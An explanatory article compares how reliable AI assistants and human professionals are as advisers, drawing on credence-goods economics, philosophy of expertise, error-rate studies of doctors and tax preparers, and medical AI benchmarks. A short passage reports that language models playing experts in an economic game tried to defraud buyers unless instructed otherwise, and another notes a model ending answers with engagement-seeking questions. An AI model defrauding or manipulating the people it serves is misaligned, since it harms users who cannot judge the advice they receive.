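# Expert advice from AI assistants and from human professionals: how reliable each is, and how to check an answer

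## Why it is hard to judge an expert's answer

AI assistants are chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train on text to produce likely continuations and then train to give useful answers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have asked AI assistants about symptoms, contracts, tax returns and pensions, which they would once have taken to a professional, meaning someone licensed or trained to advise in the field. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites consumer reports suggesting that 62% to 74% of younger American adults use generative AI to manage their money, though the reports come from companies that sell financial services.

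Professionals and AI assistants both give wrong answers, and researchers have measured how often. A wrong answer does little harm to someone who recognises it, but most people ask for expert advice because they can't judge the question themselves.

Suppose a person taking warfarin, a prescription drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The correct answer is no, unless a doctor has agreed to it, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The chatbot replies within seconds with a few tidy paragraphs, perhaps including links and a line about consulting a professional. The person can read the answer and open the links, but can't see what text the model was trained on, whether this version handles drug interactions well, or how the answer would have changed if the question had mentioned an old stomach ulcer.

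A pharmacist might look up the prescription record, ask about ulcers, and answer in one sentence. The asker can see that the pharmacist has a licence and could lose it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) traces the credibility of human experts to institutions of this kind, such as peer review, careers that reward truthfulness, and penalties for dishonesty. But the asker still can't see whether the record is complete or how well the pharmacist remembers this drug interaction. Whether the answer comes from a pharmacist or an AI assistant, the asker can't inspect the pharmacology that makes it right or wrong.

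### Credence goods

Suppose the person takes both drugs for three days and nothing happens. That doesn't show the advice was right, because many people who run a risk escape harm. If a bleed had followed, warfarin alone might have caused it. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. The term comes from *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compares credence goods with three goods that are easier to judge. Buyers already know the qualities of petrol, they can inspect clothes before paying, and they learn about a wine by drinking it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that after paying for a repair, a car owner may still not know whether the garage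 did the work it charged for or whether the car needed it.

Erlei's experiments use a standard game that shows how much money this ignorance can cost. A buyer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. One treatment costs the expert 6 and fixes either problem. A cheaper one costs 2 and fixes only the small problem. The buyer gets 10 if the problem is solved, before paying the expert, and 1.6 for walking away. An expert who faces no rules and cares only about money will always use the cheap treatment and charge the higher of the two listed prices. The buyer foresees this and expects a gain of 5 minus the price, because the treatment works half the time and the price is due regardless. At a price of 3 the buyer expects to gain 2 and takes part; at 4 the buyer walks away. The price therefore settles at 3, and buyers with a big problem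 pay without having it solved. Buyer and expert together gain 3 on average, compared with 6 under honest treatment.

Erlei found that markets of human experts and human buyers did somewhat better than predicted, partly because some experts were honest and buyers trusted them. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received did not help, but making experts liable for solving the problem did. When language models played the experts, human buyers in most cases stayed away more often unless a liability rule protected them. The prices in the game don't apply to an assistant that answers a question about ibuprofen, because it sells no treatment. The point about liability still applies, because a buyer who can't judge quality can rely on someone else having to pay for a failure.

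### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers have worked on a neighbouring problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without first becoming an expert. Goldman's expert has a large fund of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. The novice has no opinions in that field, or none firm enough to use. What remains is indirect evidence, and Goldman listed five kinds:

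- the arguments each expert gives, for their own view and against the rival's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and licences;
- signs of interest or bias;
- past track records.

*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis in philosophy, applies this list and criteria from later authors to language models. DuVall concludes that a model can count as a credible expert under the right conditions. The standard is low, because a model that already qualifies as an expert needs to meet only one criterion to be minimally credible, but the item-by-item treatment is useful.

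Of the ways to judge a human expert, comparing arguments works least well for AI. A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, so Goldman proposed watching two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other can't, he reasoned, the first probably knows more. DuVall observes that a language model can produce a reply to almost any objection, correct or not. A person who keeps challenging a chatbot about ibuprofen will keep getting rebuttals, and the number of rebuttals says very little about whether the chatbot is right.

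How much a second expert's agreement adds depends on whether the two reasoned independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a pharmacist would call a drug combination safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. Hearing "safe" then multiplies the odds of safety by 90/20, or 4.5, which takes someone from even odds to about 82%. A second pharmacist who is equally good and reasons independently multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, for about 95%. If the second merely repeats the first, the figure stays at 82%. Goldman argues that the second opinion also adds nothing when the copying is only partial, provided the second pharmacist is just as likely to follow the first into error as into truth. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption, but he accepts that going by the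 number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

DuVall argues that language models will usually agree with the consensus of a field because their training data is vast. This gives us reason to expect them to be right where the consensus is right. But a chatbot's agreement with a source is weak as independent confirmation if the model learned from that source, as when it repeats what it learned from a health website.

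Expert approval of an AI model can only partly play the role of a professional's licence. A licence certifies a person's methods as well as their knowledge, whereas experts can approve a model only by checking its outputs. DuVall notes that such approval is easy to earn, since a person who read correct answers off a toy fortune-telling ball would get it too. Marchal and colleagues want developers to meet agreed thresholds of competence in each domain, in tests supervised by experts, before wide deployment, which would come closer to a licence.

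As an example of how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot earns no commission on ibuprofen, but its owner still has interests. DuVall mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ends answers with further questions that keep the user engaged. DuVall also counts bias against every model, arguing that text written by humans always contains some. This seems hasty, because Goldman's test compares one expert with another, and the pharmacist has biases too. The main difficulty is that the asker can rarely see what a company has trained its assistant to aim for. In Erlei's game, the models acting as experts tried to defraud buyers unless their instructions gave them some concern for others, and telling buyers about those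 instructions produced large gains.

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence. For example, an ordinary person today can't say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens and credit whoever predicted it. Credence goods make this kind of check difficult because the asker may never find out whether the answer was right, so someone else has to check it. This is easier to do for AI assistants than for people, since a researcher can put a thousand questions to one version of a model, while few pharmacists would agree to answer that many.

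A chatbot's accuracy score, however, may not hold for other questions or later versions. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) stresses that accuracy varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question, and that developers change their products between major releases. Accuracy can also drop without warning, and it may do so just where the reader's own knowledge ends, which would be a coincidence with an ordinary source. In 2023 Magnus found that ChatGPT 3.5 could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science fairly well but got a closely related, obscure thesis flatly wrong. A reader who tested it on the argument would have trusted its answer about the thesis.

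*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices can't settle expert disputes on the merits, but questions whether assessing the experts instead will reliably give novices better-justified beliefs.

Even when a system is highly accurate on average, the user still has to decide whether to trust a particular answer. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that a reliable system's answer should not simply replace the user's own reasons. Lange thinks users should defer by default but hold back in four situations: the question falls outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has information that the system probably didn't consider. A layperson will seldom know where a chatbot has proved reliable or what mistakes it usually makes, but the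 person with the sore back knows about the warfarin and can notice that it was missing from the question.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model can give two different answers to the same question, partly because its words are usually chosen with some randomness. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In DuVall's example, a sentence begins "I want to go to the", and the next word is "zoo" with probability 0.2, "park" with 0.15 and "store" with 0.1. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the program picks "zoo" every time. At 1, it picks in proportion to the probabilities, so among these three words "store" comes up 22% of the time. At 2, the probabilities are closer together,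 and "store" comes up 27% of the time.

The probabilities come from training on huge collections of text. Developers then adjust them with example answers and with rewards for outputs that people or automatic graders prefer. The basic procedure doesn't look anything up. With web search, the program sends out a query, adds text from the retrieved pages to the model's input, and then generates the answer. GPT-5.2, whose training data ends in August 2025, searches when a question concerns later events and links to what it found. Search can therefore supply recent facts and sources to check, but it doesn't guarantee that a linked page says what the answer claims.

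Predicting text can evidently produce a great deal of correct content. Magnus discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a GPT model only on records of Othello games and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. DuVall cites tests in which language models outscored human chemists on certain problems but failed some easier ones. The evidence doesn't support Magnus's inference that a chatbot, because it works by predicting text, has a model of discourse but none of the world and so could never be an authority.

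Magnus is right about style. People who sound like physicists usually know some physics, because people tend to pick up the vocabulary while learning the subject. A language model gets the vocabulary directly from training on expert prose, and it writes just as well when the content is wrong. Peskoff and Stewart (2023) had ten experts assess two language models' answers to 100 expert-written questions. The answers were consistently cohesive and concise, but their accuracy was mixed. Models have become much more accurate since then, but that doesn't make the remaining errors any easier to spot from the writing.

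Fluency is not a reliable sign of expertise in humans either. Goldman warned that coached witnesses and skilled debaters can appear better informed than they are. But human advisers who do not know a subject well often hesitate or contradict themselves. Chatbots do produce hedging phrases, so Lange's argument that AI systems lack such signs of failure is too broad for them. Whether they hedge on the answers that are wrong depends on their calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. The reasoning that many models now display may make their answers harder to judge. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that it makes a system look like an authority and encourages people to defer to it. A respondent quoted in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) thought that for a non-expert "it would be hard to not believe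 the incorrect information".

### Omission and commission

An expert makes an error of commission by recommending something wrong or harmful, such as telling someone who takes warfarin that ibuprofen is fine. An error of omission is leaving out something the person needed to hear or do. For example, a chatbot might warn against ibuprofen and suggest paracetamol (acetaminophen) without adding that regular use of paracetamol can also strengthen warfarin's effect. Every sentence in that answer is true. A lawyer makes the same kind of mistake by explaining a claim correctly but never mentioning the filing deadline.

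Omissions are harder for a layperson to catch than false statements, because there is no sentence to look up. They also distort research when a study counts only false statements, since an adviser who says little will score well. Counting only missing items favours an adviser who lists everything, including advice the patient would be better off without.

### Four comparisons

The claim that AI is "better than doctors" can mean several things, and public debate tends to slide between them.

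The easiest comparison to run is between AI alone and a professional alone. Researchers give both the same written cases and mark the answers the same way, with the professionals' score as the human baseline. This can show which gives better answers when all the facts are provided. But if the question already says that the patient takes warfarin, the researcher has done part of the pharmacist's work, and the pharmacist has no chance to ask about it.

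To find out whether access to an assistant improves ordinary people's decisions, researchers have to compare people who have one with people who don't. In such a study, a person has to remember to mention that they take warfarin, understand the reply and act on it. A model that does well on written cases can therefore do badly in the study even though its knowledge hasn't changed. The result also depends on what the other group uses, since it is harder to improve on a search engine than on guesswork.

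A hospital or law firm deciding whether to buy an AI assistant needs a trial that compares professionals who use it with professionals who don't. Professionals can catch some of the assistant's errors, but they can also ignore its good advice, or accept bad advice and do worse than they would have without it. So the results are weak evidence of what happens when a patient consults the same model alone.

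Someone who has no appointment and can't afford one may otherwise get no advice at all. For that person, an assistant can be less reliable than a pharmacist and still be worth having. To judge whether it is, researchers need to know what people do when they get no answer. If someone unsure about taking ibuprofen with another medicine would have waited until the pharmacy opened, a chatbot that wrongly calls the combination safe leaves them worse off than if they had received no advice.

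## How often professionals are wrong: record reviews, second opinions and undercover tests

A chatbot's error rate is hard to interpret unless you know how often a professional would have been wrong. Professionals don't publish their error rates, so researchers have looked for errors by rereading medical records, comparing first and second opinions, and sending people undercover with problems whose answers the researchers already knew. In these studies, doctors missed a diagnosis in about 2% of visits and tax preparers got 17 out of 19 refunds wrong. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers picked their cases and what they counted as an error, though tax preparers may well be worse at their job than doctors.

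### Medical records

About 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year, according to *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014). The paper defines an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the available evidence. This excludes cases where a doctor misses a disease because its symptoms are atypical, or sensibly decides to wait and see.

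Most of the estimate is based on primary care visits at two large health systems during the year ending in September 2007. Software flagged visits that were followed by events suggesting a possible error. Two raters independently reviewed a sample of those records and, for comparison, a sample from ordinary visits.

| Within 14 days of the visit | Visits | Records read | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
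|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital stay | 1,086 | 674 | 141 | 20.9% | 227 |
| Unscheduled return visit | 14,777 | 669 | 36 | 5.4% | 795 |
| Neither | 193,810 | 614 | 13 | 2.1% | 4,104 |

The last column adds up to 5,126 errors among 81,483 patients, or 6.29%. Since about 80.5% of US adults seek outpatient care in a given year, that is 5.06% of all US adults. Adding separate estimates for missed colorectal and lung cancers raises the figure to 5.08%.

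Four fifths of the estimated errors come from the bottom row, where the raters found only 13. With so few cases, the true rate in that row could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.6%. The final figure could then be between about 3.4% and 7.9% of adults, even if every other number were exact. Singh and colleagues call 5% a minimum because records are incomplete and their method was poor at catching rare or slowly developing diseases. The method probably does miss errors, but 13 cases are too few to establish that the final figure is at least 5%.

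The same data give an error rate of about 2.4% per visit. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* used a simpler design and found a higher rate in England, 4.3% of consultations. In each of 21 general practices, two trained GPs independently read the notes of 100 randomly chosen adult consultations from 2013–2014, then jointly reviewed any that either had flagged. They agreed on a missed diagnostic opportunity in 89 of 2,057 consultations, and judged that 37% of these, or about 1.6% of all consultations, had led to moderate or severe avoidable harm. The English rate may be higher than the American one partly because the GPs included cases where an error was only "possible".

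Reviewers of the same records don't always agree. The English GPs' agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was better than in most comparable studies. Hindsight probably inflates the count of errors, because a clue looks more obvious to a reviewer who knows the final diagnosis. Incomplete notes lower the count, because reviewers can't find an error that involves a symptom the patient mentioned but the doctor never wrote down.

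More recent work gives wider ranges. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* cites published diagnostic error rates of 5% to 13% for outpatients and 5% to 23% for inpatients. It notes that earlier studies largely focused on high-risk groups, such as intensive care patients and people who died in hospital, so the top of the inpatient range is a poor guide to the risk in an ordinary hospital stay.

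### Second opinions

Another approach is to have a second doctor examine the patient and see whether the diagnosis changes. In *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, Van Such, Lohr and Beckman (2017) compared the referral diagnosis with the specialist's final diagnosis in the records of 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis was distinctly different for 62 patients (21%) and the same for 36 (12%). For the other 188, the specialist had refined or clarified the original diagnosis.

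Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients* presented this as more than one in five patients possibly having been misdiagnosed. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary visits, because primary care doctors tend to refer the patients who puzzle them. James Naessens, who led the study, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed study says*, "It's not going to be 20 percent wrong every time".

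Some of the 62 may not have been errors. A family doctor who writes down a best guess and sends the patient to a specialist has handled the case properly, even if the guess is wrong. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* similarly treats a discrepancy between diagnoses as different from an error, though easier to measure. The Mayo design also takes the specialist's diagnosis as correct, so it misses any mistake that both doctors made. It also misses cases where a doctor is confidently wrong and never refers the patient.

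When patients seek a second opinion themselves, the diagnosis seems to change less often. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review, found that the diagnosis changed in 13% to 15% of cases and was confirmed in 50% to 57%. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) found a new diagnosis in 13% of 173 patients at a Dutch university hospital. For cancer, *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* reports changes in 13 of 120 cases (11%), counting only those that altered treatment and could be expected to affect the patient's health or prognosis. The rate ranged from 1 in 30 for colorectal cancer to 5 in 30 for head and neck cancer.

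Back and neck problems produced much more disagreement. In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, a surgeon's diagnosis matched the joint view of an orthopaedic surgeon and a rehabilitation physician in 53% of 485 patients. The second opinion confirmed the diagnosis in 36 of the 99 people first diagnosed with a compressed or irritated nerve in the neck.

Second opinions change treatment more often than diagnosis. In one lung cancer study in the systematic review, the two opinions differed on 9% of diagnoses and 37% of treatment recommendations. In Burger and colleagues' study, 56% of patients started a new treatment, so most of them had received no new diagnosis. Two competent doctors can reasonably recommend different treatments, so a change in treatment is even weaker evidence that the first doctor was wrong.

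### Undercover visits to tax preparers

A tax return usually has one correct result, so a tester can work it out in advance. In early 2014 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, sent undercover investigators to 19 randomly chosen offices of tax preparation chains in one metropolitan area. In ten visits the return was for a waitress with cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. In the other nine it was for a mechanic whose family had undeclared side income. GAO prepared the correct returns itself and checked them with Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation.

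GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014) reports that two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund. The errors ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. Four more preparers came within $52, so counting near misses as correct would raise the total to six. Eighteen of the 19 chose correctly between itemised deductions and the standard one. A few mistakes caused most of the error. Seven of the ten waitress returns left out the cash tips, and three of those also claimed a tax credit for the child who lived elsewhere, which nearly doubled the refund.

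Some preparers evidently knew that the side income had to be reported. Two showed the mechanic the refund with and without it, then left it off the return. A written exam in tax law wouldn't identify preparers who know the rule and ignore it. As with other credence goods, the client may never learn that the return was wrong.

GAO warns against generalising from 19 visits. The investigators went only to chains with ten or more offices, in a state that doesn't regulate preparers, and didn't visit law firms or certified public accounting firms. An earlier round in 2006 found mistakes on all 19 visits. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) still relies on those two rounds for its undercover evidence. It adds that most states let anyone prepare returns for money, whatever their education, so many of the people in these tests are professionals only in a loose sense.

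The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit that wants Congress to regulate preparers, ran a similar test during the 2025 filing season. Its testers made 53 visits in six states to preparers without credentials, most of them small independent businesses, and obtained 25 returns, according to Leddy, in *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers*. Nine of the 11 returns for a pair of unmarried parents were wrong, as were all eight for a sole proprietor with cash income. Accounting Today's *Mystery shoppers find widespread problems at tax preparers* explains that the center built its scenarios around issues with high audit rates or frequent noncompliance, so they were harder than an average return. The error rate also leaves out the 28 visits that produced no return. Preparers typically refused because the tester had no Social Security card for a child, and some of those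 who refused may have been more careful than those who didn't.

In the latest official test, in 2025, auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), visited IRS help centres unannounced and asked one of three questions. TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026) reports that staff failed to give the correct answer in 28 (46%) of the 61 visits where they provided full assistance. Twenty of those failures were on one question, about how someone can recover their share of a joint refund when their spouse owes old taxes.

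TIGTA's 46% excludes another 19 visits in which an employee, such as a greeter at the front desk, gave a brief answer that was incomplete or inaccurate. Including them would raise the figure to 59% (47 of 80). TIGTA took its correct answers from a program that IRS staff are required to use, which generates an answer from the taxpayer's responses to a series of questions. Staff didn't always open the program. The sample wasn't random, because TIGTA chose centres that had auditors nearby.

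Audits cover far more returns than undercover visits can, but they don't show who made a mistake. GAO's analysis of a sample of IRS audits for tax years 2006 to 2009 found errors that changed the tax or refund in an estimated 60% of returns done by paid preparers, compared with 50% of those that taxpayers did themselves. This gap doesn't show that using a preparer makes errors more likely. GAO cautions that people take more complicated returns to preparers, and that preparers depend on what their clients disclose.

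### Legal case files

Legal advice rarely gives a number that can be checked, so researchers have asked experienced practitioners to read case files and grade the work. In *Contesting Professionalism* (2003), Moorhead, Paterson and Sherr used this kind of peer review to compare solicitors with non-lawyer advisers doing publicly funded work in England and Wales. The non-lawyers generally did better, and the researchers concluded that specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did. A housing specialist at an advice charity may therefore be as good a choice as a general solicitor for a housing problem.

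Peer review of files has much the same weaknesses as a review of medical records. If an adviser warned a client about a deadline by phone and made no note, the reviewer may conclude that the warning was never given. A file can also look complete when the client never mentioned a crucial letter because nobody asked. The grades also reflect the reviewers' standards, so they are better for comparing groups of advisers than for estimating how often a client gets wrong advice.

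### Why these rates don't compare with test scores

It is unsound to compare a chatbot's test score with these results for professionals. If a chatbot got 90% of a set of written medical cases right, that would not show that GPs are more accurate, even though the English reviewers found no missed opportunity in about 96% of consultations. Likewise, setting a tax chatbot's test score beside GAO's 2 out of 19 would not show that the chatbot is more accurate than tax professionals.

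One difference between tests and everyday practice is how hard the cases are. Many GP consultations involve a cold or a repeat prescription, while test writers look for cases that will separate good answers from bad ones. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), family doctors given deliberately hard simulated patients and no reference material put the correct diagnosis first only 47.8% of the time. This doesn't mean that they misdiagnose half of their actual patients.

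Record reviews are also marked differently from tests. A test answer is marked wrong if it doesn't match the key, but a diagnosis in a record review passes unless someone finds evidence against it, so undetected errors count as successes. A reviewer will also excuse a doctor who reasonably waited for more information, whereas waiting may earn no credit on a test.

Even within one source, the error rate depends on what the researchers divide by. Singh and colleagues' figures imply errors in 2.4% of primary care visits and errors affecting 5% of adults a year. They also found errors in 127 of 587 lung cancer cases (21.6%), which works out at 0.013% of all adults a year. None of these rates is equivalent to a benchmark score, which is a share of test questions.

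The hardest difference to adjust for is that the professionals' work included tasks that written cases usually leave out. Of the 89 missed opportunities in England, 61 involved the encounter with the patient, such as taking a history, doing an examination or ordering tests, and 43 involved following up or tracking results. The lung cancer errors were failures to act within seven days of a warning sign such as an abnormal chest X-ray. A written case usually supplies the history and the X-ray result together, so it doesn't test history-taking or follow-up.

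## AI and doctors answering the same written cases

Many language models now outscore general doctors on hard written cases about treatment. The evidence is weaker on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). For example, the widely reported figure that ChatGPT Health underestimated half of emergencies comes from only two illnesses.

### How researchers build and mark a test

Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built their test from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford in 2023 and 2024. Specialists answer these questions from the patient's records, without seeing the patient. The researchers chose 100 questions, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients.

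In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She wants to continue, and her doctor asks whether she can. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, calling her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger.

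The researchers needed an answer key that covered almost anything a model might suggest, so that they could mark thousands of answers. They asked eight language models for good and bad ideas on every case, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission. For a simple urinary infection, a good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. A plan that adds opioids or a trip to the emergency room loses marks. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way.

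A language model then compares each answer with the key. Its verdicts agreed with physicians' verdicts at 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the physicians agreed with each other at 0.78. Automated marking seems to work much worse without a detailed key. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which language models that gave answers an overall score agreed at 0.04, which is close to chance.

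The choice of cases also affects the score. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time. But 25 of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so sending everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies. The models did well on the emergencies and more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home.

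### What NOHARM found

The first version of NOHARM, from December 2025, tested 31 models. The best made about 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst about 40. An imaginary adviser who always reassured the patient and did nothing would have made 29 per 100, so by this measure the worst models were more dangerous than no advice. About 77% of the severe errors were omissions.

Wu and colleagues published an enlarged version in 2026, adding ten variants of each of the 100 cases. Each variant changes a detail, such as the patient's medical history, but not the right advice. They tested 20 models and four clinical tools, which search medical articles or guidelines before they answer. The safest system gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the least safe did so in 24.6%. This time every system was safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe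 harm in 37% of cases. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases.

Comparing the two versions doesn't show how much models improved, because the researchers must have changed how they count. The figure for an adviser who does nothing, whose performance can't change, went from 29 errors per 100 cases to severe harm in 37% of cases. The new counting may explain as much of the fall in the worst score, from 40 to 24.6, as better models do.

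These percentages aren't injury rates either, because they assume that a doctor carries out the plan exactly as written. A doctor who reads a plan that never mentions follow-up might well arrange it anyway.

Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in the enlarged version. This is partly due to the marking, as Wu and colleagues concede that their automatic grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which both models and general doctors may leave out as beyond the question. General-purpose models also did better when their instructions asked for a complete plan, so the test partly measures how much a model writes. Still, an omission counted as severe only if three physicians agreed that it could cause severe harm, so these errors are hard to dismiss as trivial.

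*IatroBench* (2026), a separate test, scored six models for both kinds of harm and found the same pattern, with all six scoring higher for omission than for commission. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.28 and 0.60. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, at 0.79, but it also did the scoring, which is some reason to doubt its lead.

The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four tools, though AMBOSS advertises the lowest rate of severe errors, 2.9%, and Doximity advertises first place overall. A hospital choosing between them has little reason to rely on the ranking.

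### The comparison with doctors

For the first version, ten general physicians answered 30 of the cases, and the best model scored higher on safety than they did. This comparison favours the AI, because the researchers could pick the best of 31 models after seeing the scores. Suppose all 31 were exactly as good as the doctors, and luck typically moved a model's score by 4 points up or down. If the scores were independent, the highest would still beat the doctors by about 8 points on average. The advantage from picking the highest score would be smaller in practice, because the models all answered the same cases and would tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

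In a later trial with 101 physicians using the enlarged version, many models working alone scored higher than general doctors did, even when the doctors had AI help. That kind of luck can't explain this result.

The choice of questions also helps the models. Each question came from a primary care doctor who was unsure enough to ask a specialist, so the physicians taking the test faced problems that had already stumped someone like them. Wu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to straightforward visits or to hospital patients. Specialists helped write the answer key, so the test can't show whether a model is better than a specialist. It does suggest that a good model can help a patient who faces a three-month wait to see a specialist.

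### Do doctors still judge treatment better?

NOHARM's answer key consists of things a doctor might do, so it tests trade-offs in treatment that exam questions rarely cover, such as whether a small chance of finding cancer justifies a biopsy. The general doctors scored lower than many of the models. This is evidence against the common view that doctors are still better at deciding what to do about a disease, even if AI is good at naming it.

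Google's AMIE, a research system for medical conversations, also did well on treatment. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu et al., 2025) compared it with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios, each spanning several visits. Actors played the patients and typed their side of the conversation. Specialists judged AMIE's overall management of the cases no worse than the doctors', and its choices of tests and treatments more precise. However, doctors rarely treat patients by typing, and the specialists judged plans partly by how well they followed clinical guidelines, which AMIE could consult at length. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a later test of the system in a primary care clinic.

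Doctors seem to show more restraint than AI models. In a study of 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). Higher spending isn't necessarily worse care, because an extra scan sometimes finds something. But every test can also produce a false alarm that leads to more tests, and the patient may have to pay for all of them.

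This difference would hardly affect NOHARM scores. Its raters were told to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost. They often placed wasteful actions in the middle of the scale, where they count as neither omission nor commission and change the overall score only slightly. A model that orders every reasonable test avoids omissions, which are most of the severe errors, and loses few points for the unnecessary tests. So the claim that doctors judge treatment better looks wrong if it means that they forget less or follow guidelines more closely, but it may still be right if it means that they know better when not to intervene.

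### Audits of answers to health questions

NOHARM's questions come from doctors, but other researchers have graded chatbots' answers to questions the public might ask. Yesil (2026) reports in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* that consumer chatbots answered nearly 24% of basic health questions inaccurately. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe.

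The two results are compatible because an answer can be inaccurate without being unsafe. If a chatbot gives the wrong incubation period for flu, a strict marker will mark the answer inaccurate, but few people will come to harm. Telling someone on warfarin to take ibuprofen is both inaccurate and unsafe. An audit's headline figure therefore depends heavily on whether the markers were judging accuracy or safety.

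### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the test described in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The product then ran on a small version of GPT-5. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios and made two versions of each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of these 60 cases, changing the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered an opinion such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

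ChatGPT Health had to explain its view in at most 150 words and then choose one letter:

- A: monitor at home;
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks;
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours;
- D: go to the emergency department now.

The researchers prompted the AI to use only the information provided and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Three of them, all physicians, had used clinical guidelines to set the correct letters. They judged that half the cases had one correct letter and that either of two neighbouring letters was acceptable for the rest.

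Among cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health did well on those of intermediate urgency, getting 93% of B cases and 77% of C cases right. It was right on only 35% of cases where the patient could stay at home, mostly because it recommended appointments that weren't needed. In 33 of its 64 answers to emergency cases (52%), it rated the case as less urgent than it was.

Those 64 answers came from four cases, each in 16 variants. The cases described two patients. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. The other was a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 33 errors, 28 were in answers about the patient with asthma.

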